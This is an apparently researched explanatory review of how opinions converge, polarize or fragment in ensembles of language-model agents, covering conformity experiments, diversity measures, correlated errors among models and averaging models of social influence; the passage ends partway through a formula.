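# Diversity and consensus in ensembles of AI agents: when interaction produces uniform opinion and when it produces noise

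## What can happen when AI agents see one another's answers

An ensemble of AI agents is a set of programs, each running on a large language model, that work on the same question or task. If the agents can read one another's answers, the group's opinion can change in ways that their separate answers would not have predicted. The group may settle on one view, divide into lasting camps, or keep shifting. Exchanging messages can help the group agree on a convention, but it can also spread a mistake or narrow the range of ideas the group produces.

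A simple experiment illustrates the range of outcomes. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) set up groups of 50 agents, all running on Gemma 3 27B, and gave each agent a starting position on a question with two possible answers. They repeatedly picked an agent at random, told it the positions of all the others, and asked which position it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nothing in the prompt rewarded agreement.

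On one question, 50 agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When they started evenly split, they consistently converged on self-identification. When 35 started in favour of biological sex classification, some of the 25 runs ended with nearly all the agents favouring self-identification and others with nearly all favouring biological sex classification. When 45 started in favour of biological sex classification, almost every run ended with that option. But when agents using the same model chose between renewable energy and fossil fuels, they ended up favouring renewables from every starting split tested.

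### Agents, context and chance

An agent is a language model that runs with its own instructions and context, and can read messages and act on them. The context is all the text the model is given when it answers, including the instructions, the question, any documents, and any messages from other agents. The 50 agents in the experiment shared one set of weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, and these did not change during a run. An agent "changed its mind" only in the sense that a new list of other agents' positions led to a different answer.

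Two copies of a model with the same context can still disagree. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and the software then uses those probabilities to draw one at random. The sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of giving answer A and a 30% chance of giving answer B at a temperature of 1. Of 50 copies answering separately, about 35 will give A and 15 will give B. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of A rises to about 84%, so about 42 copies will give it, and near zero all of them will. Experimenters can't adjust the temperature of every current model. The setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

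This randomness can determine the outcome for a whole group. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) gave 32 agents different personas and let them exchange messages for eight rounds about mathematics problems or political statements. They used four models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and ran each set-up four times with the same personas, question and connections. The four runs often ended differently. For example, the initial majority could survive in one run and be overturned in another.

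Chance differences of this kind can spread only if the agents are coupled, meaning that an agent's answer changes with the answers it sees from others. Fifty agents that never see each other's answers are uncoupled, like respondents to an opinion poll. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measures coupling as the distance an agent moves toward a peer's answer, divided by the distance between their answers before the move. An agent that gives a claim a 40% chance of being true, reads a peer who says 80%, and moves to 60% has gone half the way and scores 0.5. An agent that adopts the peer's view scores 1, one that ignores the peer scores 0, and one that moves away has a negative score.

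Which agents can see one another's answers also varies from one system to another. Researchers represent these connections as a network, whose layout is called its topology. An agent's number of connections is its degree. In the 50-agent experiment, every agent saw every other agent's answers. Agreement alone doesn't prove that agents influenced one another, because copies of one model often make the same mistakes before they exchange any answers.

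### Four ways a run can end

For questions with a right answer, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), in *Flag Game*, sort the outcomes into four classes. Their agents each see a small piece of a hidden national flag and exchange guesses about the country. The classes depend on the agents' final answers:

- **Correct consensus:** at least 85% of the agents name the same country, and it is the right one.
- **Wrong consensus:** at least 85% name the same country, and it is the wrong one.
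- **Polarization:** no country reaches 85%, but at least two have 25% or more each.
- **Fragmentation:** anything else, typically answers scattered over many countries.

In one set of runs with GPT-4o agents, the outcome changed with group size. Each agent saw a piece of the French flag, and an agent whose piece showed no blue could plausibly take it for Peru's flag, which is red and white. Four agents together did not have enough decisive evidence. Sixteen agents agreed on France, but sixty-four split between France and Peru.

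The cut-offs are conventions and can give odd results. In a group of four, a single dissenter leaves a 75–25 division, which counts as polarization. In a group of 20, if 16 agents agree and the other four all give different answers, the run counts as fragmentation despite its large majority. Pavlova and Tanaka tested their choice by varying the consensus threshold between 75% and 100% and the camp threshold between 15% and 35%. Researchers who study human opinion often use "fragmentation" for any division into several like-minded groups, which would include much of what Pavlova and Tanaka call polarization.

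When only two answers are possible, disorder means that agents flip back and forth while the total stays near an even split, rather than that their answers scatter. A single count of 25 votes to 25 could reflect this flipping or two firm camps. To tell them apart, El and colleagues took each agent's vote five times per round and averaged the results, counting one answer as +1 and the other as −1. They then squared each agent's average and called the mean of these squares across the group conviction. Two equal camps whose agents never change their votes have a net opinion of 0 and a conviction of 1. If every agent splits its votes three to two, with half the agents leaning each way, the net opinion is also 0 but conviction is only 0.04, a state El and colleagues call indifference.

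The desirable end state depends on the task. When the choice is only a convention, such as which of two equally good file formats to use, any agreement is better than none. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) describes a game of this kind, in which agents on a network earn more if they all choose the same colour. ChatGPT 5.6-sol went against the majority of its neighbours far less often than the other models and earned the highest payoff. The same readiness to follow would be unwelcome if the neighbours were wrong or malicious. Agents can also settle on a poor convention. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* gives the example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the codebase.

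On a factual question, the best outcome is consensus on the correct answer. Pavlova and Tanaka argue that polarization can be less dangerous than consensus on a wrong answer, even though it lowers average accuracy. If every agent adopts a false belief, the group has nothing left to correct itself with, whereas a divided group still contains the true answer. This helps only if a later step, such as a check against outside evidence, can identify which camp is right.

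When agents are searching for ideas, early agreement causes a different problem, because the group stops looking for alternatives. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study groups of agents that write research proposals, and treat variety as part of such a group's purpose. But in physics and policy tasks, where facts or an established consensus constrain the answer, they consider low diversity appropriate and warn that forcing more of it may produce fabrications.

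### Measuring agreement and variety

When agents choose between two options, A and B, the usual measure is the collective opinion, m, which is the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B. If 35 of 50 agents choose A and 15 choose B, m is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. It runs from −1, when every agent chooses B, to +1, when every agent chooses A.

Often it does not matter which option wins, so agreement can be measured by the coordination level |m|, which is m without its sign. It is 1 when all agents agree on either option and 0 when they split evenly. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) used this measure for groups of 50 agents choosing between two options with no reason to prefer either. Groups running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached 1 in all 20 runs. Groups running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did, and their coordination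 level fluctuated erratically. Those models are long out of date, but the results clearly show that the same procedure can produce order or disorder depending on the model.

When there are more than two possible answers, diversity can be measured as an effective number of opinions. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how opinions spread, calculates this number by squaring each answer's share, adding up the squares, and dividing 1 by the total. Four equally popular answers give 4. Three answers with shares of 90%, 5% and 5% give about 1.2, which describes that group better than a plain count of three.

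Free text needs another step, since no two research proposals are word for word the same. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. If we picture each list as an arrow, the cosine similarity of two texts is 1 when their arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, which is taken to mean that the texts have nothing in common. The mean pairwise similarity is the average over all pairs, so three texts whose pairs have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.7. Some researchers report distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity.

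The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct ideas. The calculation, which *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) sets out, starts from a square table of the similarities between all n texts. Dividing every entry by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ, roughly the weights of the independent themes in the set, are never negative and add up to 1. The score is then

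exp(−Σ λ log λ),

the exponential of the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread. Two texts with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and a score of about 1.75: more than one idea, but not quite two.

An idealized example with eight texts shows how the two measures differ. Two texts have a similarity of 1 if they express the same idea and 0 if they don't.

| Eight texts containing | Mean pairwise similarity | Vendi score |
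|---|---|---|
| one idea | 1.00 | 1 |
| two ideas, four texts each | 0.43 | 2 |
| four ideas, two texts each | 0.14 | 4 |
| eight ideas | 0.00 | 8 |

The Vendi score doubles each time the number of ideas doubles, while the mean similarity changes less and less. The Vendi score can be as high as the number of texts, so it is safest to compare sets of the same size, using the same embedding model for both.

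Chen and colleagues tested such measures against five expert annotators, who judged which of two sets of proposals was more diverse. The Vendi score matched the experts in 87% of cases and mean pairwise distance in 81%. A measure based on how far the proposals lie from the group's average matched in 82%. All three are therefore usable for comparing groups, but none of them measures quality, so a set of unrelated bad ideas scores very well.

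Diversity among the agents in one run is also separate from diversity across repeated runs. In the 50-agent experiment that began with 35 agents on one side, almost every agent in a finished run held the same opinion, but different runs ended on opposite opinions. Chen and colleagues found the reverse in discussions among agents running mainly on DeepSeek-V3, where the ideas within a session could vary around an agreed direction even while the pool of proposals from many separate sessions stayed narrow. Someone who runs an ensemble once will notice only the variety within that run, but a research field that receives the output of thousands of runs depends on the variety across them.

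### Order and disorder

Many researchers who study these outcomes use an analogy from the physics of magnets. In a simple model of iron, each atom carries a spin, a tiny magnet that points up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to line up, while heat flips them at random. When the iron is cold, the pull between neighbours outweighs the effect of heat, so most spins point the same way and the whole piece is magnetic, but at high temperatures the spins are scrambled and cancel out. In a large piece of iron, this change happens abruptly at a critical temperature, and physicists call it a phase transition.

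For agents, each spin becomes an agent's answer to a question with two options, and the collective opinion m corresponds to the iron's magnetization. Whether the group is ordered or disordered depends on how strongly agents follow one another compared with how randomly they answer. If neither option has an advantage, an ordered group can end up on either, just as the iron can end up magnetized in either direction. A built-in preference for one option acts like an outside magnet held near the iron.

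*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes the comparison almost literally, placing agents on a square grid like atoms in a crystal. Each agent in turn gets a list of its neighbours' yes-or-no states and the question "What state would you like to have?" The comparison also works without a grid. In the Curie–Weiss model, which De Marzo and his co-authors use, every spin responds to the average of all the others.

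In a magnet, temperature stands for all the disorder that works against alignment, whereas a language model's sampling temperature controls only the randomness of its word choice. An agent with a very strong tendency to follow the majority may therefore keep following it even at a high sampling temperature. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) treats sampling temperature as the control that determines whether agents come to share a word, but whether it has that effect in other set-ups needs to be tested. A true phase transition also requires a very large system. In a group of a few dozen agents, the same change is gradual and is called a crossover, so a steep curve from 50 agents does not establish that a transition exists.

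Physicists applied this picture to people long before language models existed. Starnini and colleagues trace opinion dynamics, the study of how individual beliefs and public opinion change, to work of the 1970s and early 1980s that described social interaction with the tools of statistical physics. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) notes that models first built for magnets are now standard for many kinds of interacting populations. In the classical models, the researcher chooses a rule for how a person reacts to others, such as copying a randomly chosen neighbour, and works out what the population will do. Nobody has written such a rule for a language model, so experimenters have to find it by showing agents many different states of the group and recording their answers.

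## What agents have in common before they communicate

The conclusion a group of agents reaches depends partly on what each agent would have answered alone. Combining their answers can make the group more accurate than any one agent if their mistakes are independent. The gain is much smaller when agents share training data and methods, because they then tend to make the same mistakes.

### Why pooling independent answers works

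In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, explained how a majority can be right more often than its members. Suppose nine agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and one agent's mistake makes no other mistake more likely. The chance that exactly k of N agents are right is

C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

where p is each agent's accuracy and C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of N. The majority is right if at least five of the nine are. Adding up the chances for five, six, seven, eight and nine gives about 73%. With 25 agents the figure is 85%, and with 101 it is 98%. This is the Condorcet jury theorem: as the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100%.

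*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: there are exactly two options, all agents are equally accurate, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they answer independently. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single agent, and nine agents produce a correct majority 27% of the time.

A similar rule holds for numerical estimates. The squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers:

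(average − truth)² = mean of (answer − truth)² − mean of (answer − average)².

Suppose the truth is 100, and two agents answer 80 and 130. Their squared errors are 400 and 900, with a mean of 650. Their average is 105, and each answer is 25 away from it, so the variance is 625. The squared error of the average is the mean squared error minus the variance, or 650 − 625 = 25. If the agents answer 120 and 130 instead, their individual errors are just as large, but the variance is only 25 and the squared error of the average is 625. Averaging helps more in the first case because one error is positive and the other negative, so they partly cancel. More variance doesn't always make the average more accurate, since a wild answer also raises the mean squared error.

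### Counting correlated agents

The correlation between two agents' errors, ρ, is 1 if they always fail on the same questions and 0 if one agent's failures give no clue to the other's. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives what this does to an average. If each agent's error has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of N agents has variance

σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

For independent agents it would be σ²/N. The correlated group's average is therefore as variable as that of a smaller independent group, whose size is the effective number of opinions:

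N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Nine agents with an error correlation of 0.5 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent agents. Adding more agents with the same correlation can never raise this number above 2, because the limit is 1 divided by the correlation. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a similar correlation, about 0.52, among five models, which counted as 1.6 independent models.

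This formula describes the variance of an average and doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. For that, Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, treat each agent's answer as the result of a hidden score with a shared part and a private part. In a very large group the private parts cancel out, but the shared part remains. The majority is then wrong with probability

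Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is now the "latent" correlation between the hidden scores. With agents that are right 60% of the time and a latent correlation of 0.5, even an endless supply of voters gives a majority that is right only 64% of the time. Nine independent agents do better. A latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.33 between the right-or-wrong results, so the two kinds of figure aren't interchangeable.

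### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The comparison covered questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random picks. Pairs from the same company matched more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. All these models date from before mid-2025.

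Random choice is a weak baseline for judging shared errors, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tempting options still mislead many models at once. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

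In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated the effective number for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Over 1,000 items, the mean error correlation was 0.39, which gave the nine models an effective number of 2.18. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

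Some of this overlap could come from items that are hard for everyone. Kohli controlled for this by grouping items by how much the human annotators disagreed, but that explained only 7% of the shortfall. Finer groups explained 13% to 34% across three datasets. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

Shared mistakes also make agreement less informative. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if they had been independent. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that someone overseeing such a system could mistake a shared failure for corroboration.

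Adding more models hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models counted as only 2.0 to 2.2 when they scored each answer as right or wrong. The number depends on the measure. When the researchers compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of human answers, the same 32 models were worth 2.3 to 3.8 independent human annotators.

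Copies of one model overlap more than models from different families do. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as fact checking and code review. Repeated samples from the same model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, while pairs from different model families averaged about 0.6. A majority vote among three samples from the same model brought almost no benefit.

Two other papers measured the ordinary correlation between errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested models on reasoning problems, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels. The table lists their results alongside Kohli's.

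| Error correlation | Samples of one model | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| *SynthAVE* | – | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Kohli | – | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Models from different families are less alike on average, but the benefit of mixing them varies from pair to pair. In Kohli's data, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

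### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Open-ended questions have no wrong answers, so researchers measure how similar models are by comparing the text of their answers. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models 100 such questions, 50 times each. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the mean cosine similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had mean similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Some answers were identical. For example, two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page.

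These figures should be compared with a baseline of answers to the same question, because any two such answers share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Unrelated answers to different questions score only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The answer pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, which still indicates some convergence, but less than the original comparison suggested.

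Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. But the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so without comparable human answers it's unclear whether the models are unusually narrow. Prompts that asked for unexpected imagery made the texts measurably more varied, but didn't clearly increase the number of distinct ideas.

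The lack of a baseline also affects research on committees whose members differ only in their instructions. In *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, Patel (2026) gave three agents running on Qwen2.5-14B the roles of methodical solver, sceptical verifier and concise expert. Their written reasoning on 100 school maths problems had a mean similarity of 0.888. The mean was 0.908 when measured with a different embedding model on half of the problems.

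Patel also reported an effective rank of 2.17 out of 3, which makes the texts look much more diverse because effective rank gives small differences more weight than the related Vendi score does. If every pair of texts had a similarity of 0.888, their Vendi score would be only about 1.4. Three solutions to one maths problem will also share numbers and terms even if the agents reason differently. Li and Hai's near-perfect correlations are stronger evidence that copies of a model are redundant, because they compare which cases the copies got wrong.

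### When many agents choose the same action

Shared habits can cause practical problems when agents act in the same environment. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several cases in groups of Claude agents. In one, 30 agents using the same model came online at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents were free to create anything impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could communicate, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

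When agents independently make the same choice, the result can be as minor as a duplicate branch name or as serious as an overloaded system. When agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity, they wrote programs that polled it 30 times a second. In one run the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all run on Claude. These cases are anecdotes with no comparison group of people or mixed models, so they don't show how common such failures are.

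Using different models may not solve the queue problem either. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) simulated seven agents competing for one to six places. Groups that mixed GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models and adapted their strategies overloaded the resource more often than the simplest identical agents when there were fewer than four places, and less often when there were more. But the identical agents had a large advantage, because Johnson modeled them as independent coin flips with the odds already matched to the number of places. The language models were also very small and years out of date, so the result is weak evidence about the agents in Anthropic's experiments.

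### Whether mixing models helps

If models from different companies make somewhat different mistakes, combining them seems likely to help. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) had several models answer a question and another model merge their answers, and reported that merging answers from different models consistently gave better results than using answers from only one. This arrangement is simpler than a debate, a mixed team in the Flag Game or a long brainstorming conversation, where the agents also react to one another.

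*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with the same six models and reached the opposite conclusion. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-based judge compares answers with a reference, the mixture had a win rate of 59.1%, while six samples from the strongest model, WizardLM-2-8x22B, merged in the same way, reached 65.7%. On their own, the other five models had win rates of 25% to 44%, against WizardLM's 53%. In further tests on general knowledge, coding and maths, greater diversity helped when answer quality was equal, but quality had the larger effect.

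A majority vote among different agents can be less accurate than the best agent alone, even when their errors are independent. Suppose one of three agents is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 86.8% of the time. If the two weaker agents are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 92.8% of the time. The vote beats the best agent only when the weaker two are each right more than 75% of the time.

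Mixing models tends to do better in comparisons where the models are equally accurate, though not always. On problems from AIME 2024, a maths competition, *LLMs as a Jury* compared panels of two to four different models with repeated samples from single models of the same average accuracy. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points higher. Li, Lin and their co-authors found no advantage when they mixed Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, which had almost equal scores on a general knowledge test. The mixture scored 70.7%, between the 69.0% from six Qwen samples and the 71.3% from six Llama samples.

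Newer results also differ on whether combining models helps. The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its 21 members, even though it was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), combining R1-8B with either of two stronger models gave lower accuracy than a vote among eight answers from the stronger model alone.

Which models are on a panel can matter more than how many companies they come from. Li, Yu and Li checked every possible panel of five or seven models from their pools. In each case, at least one panel beat the panel of individually most accurate models on both accuracy and diversity. Replacing at most two members raised the study's main diversity measure by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The swaps removed strong models that duplicated one another and added models that ranked 15th or lower. Finding such a panel requires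 questions with known answers, as does finding the best single model.

A single model can also produce useful variety when it is given different inputs. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model for three classifiers of speakers at council meetings, each with a different form of input. The classifiers were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. For each classifier, between 24% and 30% of its errors were unique to it.

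## Measuring how strongly one agent moves another

Researchers who study human opinion often describe social influence with averaging formulas. Experimenters can test the same formulas on AI agents by changing the opinion one agent appears to hold and measuring how far another agent's answer shifts.

### Averaging the opinions of others

In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it can see, usually including its own:

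xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

Here xᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion after t rounds, expressed as a number, such as its support for a claim on a scale from 0 to 100. Wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, which is zero if i can't see j. Each agent's weights add up to 1. Suppose three agents hold opinions of 20, 50 and 80. If the agent at 20 gives itself a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, its opinion moves to 10 + 12.5 + 20 = 42.5.

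Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* that this process brings the whole group to a single value if influence can travel from every agent to every other and at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion. That value is an average of the starting opinions, weighted toward the most central agents. No agent's opinion can ever move outside the range of the group's starting opinions.

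Real groups often keep disagreeing. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen accounted for this by anchoring each agent to its first opinion:

x(t+1) = γWx(t) + (1 − γ)x(0).

In this formula, x(t) is the list of all the agents' opinions after t rounds, x(0) is their starting opinions, and W is the table of weights. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the share of each new opinion that comes from the group, and the remaining 1 − γ comes from the agent's starting opinion. If γ is 0, no agent changes its opinion, and if γ is 1, the formula is the same as DeGroot's.

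When all agents weight each other equally, each moves toward the group's mean, m, which stays constant. After one round, agent i is at γm + (1 − γ)xᵢ(0) and remains there, so its distance from the mean is 1 − γ times what it was at the start. If opinions start between 20 and 80 with a mean of 50, they end between about 33 and 67 when γ is 0.43, and between 24.5 and 75.5 when γ is 0.15.

Both formulas usually take the weights from the network of who can see whom. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this overstates how much information a group of AI agents pools, because an agent that receives ten messages may respond to only one or two of them.

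### The coupling gain

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured γ directly. An agent with an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 saw one neighbour's opinion and gave an updated answer. Yang varied the neighbour's opinion, fitted a straight line to the answers, and called the line's slope the coupling gain. An agent that answers 44 when its neighbour says 20, and 56 when its neighbour says 80, has a coupling gain of 12/60 = 0.2.

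The slope differs slightly from Dhayalkar's ratio, which is the share of the gap to a peer that an agent closes. If an agent would have raised its answer by five points anyway, the ratio counts those points as influence, but the slope doesn't, because they raise all the answers equally.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest coupling gain of five 2026 models, at 0.43. Qwen3.7 Max scored 0.28, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.25, GPT-5.5 0.18 and Claude Opus 4.8 0.15. With 20 repeats per model, the uncertainty was much smaller than most of the gaps between models, and rewording the prompt made little difference. Eleven models with downloadable weights, most of them older, scored between 0.25 and 0.34.

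A high gain isn't necessarily a response to social pressure. In a control experiment, Yang replaced the neighbour's opinion with an impersonal number. DeepSeek's gain was 0.47 with a neighbour and 0.50 with the number, while Claude's was 0.11 and 0.09. Whether a relevant figure in the prompt came from another agent made little difference to how strongly the agents responded to it.

Liu (2026), in *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Five GPT-4o agents with different personas assessed gender stereotypes about jobs by assigning probabilities to five categories. They did this for ten rounds, and in some rounds the prompt included the other agents' average assessment. Liu measured how far each agent's new answer was from its previous position using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Liu's Coupling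 Amplification Factor is the average shift in a communicating group divided by the average shift among isolated agents. A value below 1 means that agents' answers shifted less when they could see the group's view.

The factor was 0.80 with the other agents' assessments, 0.98 without communication, and 1.08 when irrelevant Wikipedia text replaced the assessments. Liu therefore called the effect specifically social, but the Wikipedia text differed from the assessments in relevance as well as source. Yang's impersonal number was relevant but had no social source, and it moved agents almost as much as a neighbour did. The two results are compatible if agents respond to relevant information regardless of who supplies it, although the models and tasks were different.

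The factor is also a less direct measure of coupling than Yang's slope. The prompt repeated each agent's own previous position and told it how much weight to give to itself and to the others, so some of the steadiness could have appeared without any peers. Liu acknowledges that the study has no control for this. Liu reports a factor of 1.14 for groups of three, without a margin of error. The factor was 0.39 for Qwen3.7-Plus and 0.03 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek figure mostly reflects the output format, because the agents copied one another's structured answers and sometimes all returned identical numbers.

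Liu also included the group's view in the prompt in only some rounds of a run, using ten categories instead of five. The average shift was 0.046 in rounds where agents saw the others' answers and 0.116 in rounds where they didn't. Seeing those answers had no lasting effect. When the prompt included the group's view in every round, the shift fell from 0.438 to 0.001 over ten rounds. An agent's opinion can therefore be coupled to the group's while the group's messages are in its context and become independent again when they are removed.

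### From one neighbour to a group

Under the Friedkin–Johnsen formula, a complete network, in which every agent sees every other, would keep 57% of its initial spread with DeepSeek's coupling gain and 85% with Claude's. Yang's complete networks kept far less, with a final spread of 3.6 points for DeepSeek and 0.2 points for Claude. The Claude result would match the formula only if the agents had started within about a quarter of a point of one another.

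One reason is that agents adjust from their latest opinion, which changes each round. Yang tested whether an agent's new answer depended more on its first opinion or its most recent one. For Claude and GPT-5.5, the most recent opinion dominated, and the first had a weight of at most 0.08. If an agent moves 15% of the remaining distance to the group's mean each round, about 20% (0.85¹⁰) of the original distance is left after ten rounds. Under these conditions, a low coupling gain delays agreement but doesn't prevent it.

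*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) reports equally weak anchoring in groups of 30 agents that discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. The agents ran on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3. An agent's starting opinion never had a weight above 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding the agent of it.

The other reason is that a model's response to one neighbour is a poor guide to its response to several. When five neighbours stated numerical opinions instead of one, Claude's coupling gain rose from 0.15 to 0.42 and GPT-5.5's from 0.18 to 0.67. The gain also depended on the form of the message. When one neighbour gave a written argument instead of a number, GPT-5.5's gain rose to 0.35 but DeepSeek's fell to 0.27.

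Yang then measured how strongly a whole group's written arguments moved an agent. Separately, Yang had groups of six agents discuss a question in writing for four rounds.

| Model | Coupling gain, one neighbour's number | Pull of a group's written arguments | Final spread of written discussions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
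| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

Groups of the two models with the lowest coupling gains from a single neighbour reached near-agreement, while groups of the other three models stayed far apart. This is the reverse of the order the gains would suggest. The same two models also ended closer together than the others in groups of ten and on sparser networks. However, on a ring where each agent had two neighbours, even their groups had a spread of about 35 points.

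Across sixteen models, the pull of a group's written arguments had a correlation of −0.70 with the final spread (p = 0.008), meaning that a stronger pull went with less disagreement. This correlation accounts for about half of the variation in spread between models. Mixtral-8x22B was an exception, since its agents responded strongly to a group in the test but their discussions didn't converge.

The models that respond most to one neighbour may generally respond least to a group, but this is less certain. Over fifteen models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.48, with a p-value of 0.07, which Yang describes as only suggestive. The comparison also switched from one neighbour to several and from numbers to text at the same time. If the pattern holds, it would be a problem for the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen formulas, in which an agent that follows one neighbour must also follow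 five neighbours who agree. DeepSeek is the clearest case against them, because one written argument had a pull of 0.27 and a group's arguments had almost none.

Yang is the sole author, and the groups had only six to ten agents, so these results need repeating at a larger scale. In any case, someone who wants to predict a group's behaviour should measure how an agent responds to a group, using the kind of messages the agents will exchange. For choices between two options, the majority force β measures this response by relating an agent's choice to one option's lead in the group.

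### Averaging, or returning to the model's own answer

Agents can reach agreement by averaging their opinions or by each drifting to the answer the model would have given anyway. The two processes look identical in a single run. To tell them apart, Yang started groups from different average opinions and checked whether the final average depended on the initial one.

The test adds a pull of strength η (eta) toward the model's own answer, p, to the Friedkin–Johnsen formula:

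x(t+1) = γWx(t) + (1 − γ − η)x(0) + ηp.

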